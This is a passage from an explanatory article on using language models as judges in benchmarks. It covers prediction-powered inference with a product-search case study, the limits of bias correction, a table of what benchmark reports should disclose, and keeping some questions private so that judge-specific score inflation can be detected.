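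The method has worked with real judges. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied it to product search. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. Using 60,000 judged queries was hardly better than using 3,000. In a live shopping system, the method ranked three versions using 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgments, and a later test on customers confirmed the order. The uncorrected judge couldn't tell the versions apart. A random guess would get the order right one time in six, so this single success is encouraging but not conclusive.

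The correction holds only for answers like those in the sample. If developers start training models to score well with the judge, the old estimate of its bias no longer applies, and people have to mark a fresh sample of the new models' answers. Since human verdicts are expensive, it makes sense to collect most of them for the top candidates, where a small bias is most likely to change the ranking.

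### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can't assess any of this unless they know which model did what. Arawjo's checklist covers the judge and the human sample. A benchmark built on model-written answers needs to report more:

| Part of the benchmark | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Questions, references and baseline answers | Which people or exact model versions wrote them, and which candidates are related to those models |
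| Human checking | Who checked, whether they saw the model's answer before forming their own, whether they could rewrite it, and how much they changed |
| Ratings | The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and any overlap between the data used to tune it and the data used to test it |
| Human verdicts | How the builder sampled the answers, who marked them, how well they agreed with one another and with the judge, and what correction the builder applied |
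| Alternative scores | Every candidate's score and rank with a judge from another family, and with references that neither it nor its relatives wrote |

The builder should report the alternative scores for each candidate, because two rankings can correlate highly overall and still differ at the top. For X and Y, the builder would report that X leads by 7 points on its own references and trails by 3 on Y's. A reader who saw only the first result would reasonably conclude that X was well ahead.

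Disclosing the judge's details also helps developers who want to train their models to score well with it. A builder can limit this by publishing the details but keeping some questions and their human verdicts private. If a new model does much better with the public judge than with people on the private questions, the judge's bias probably accounts for part of its score.
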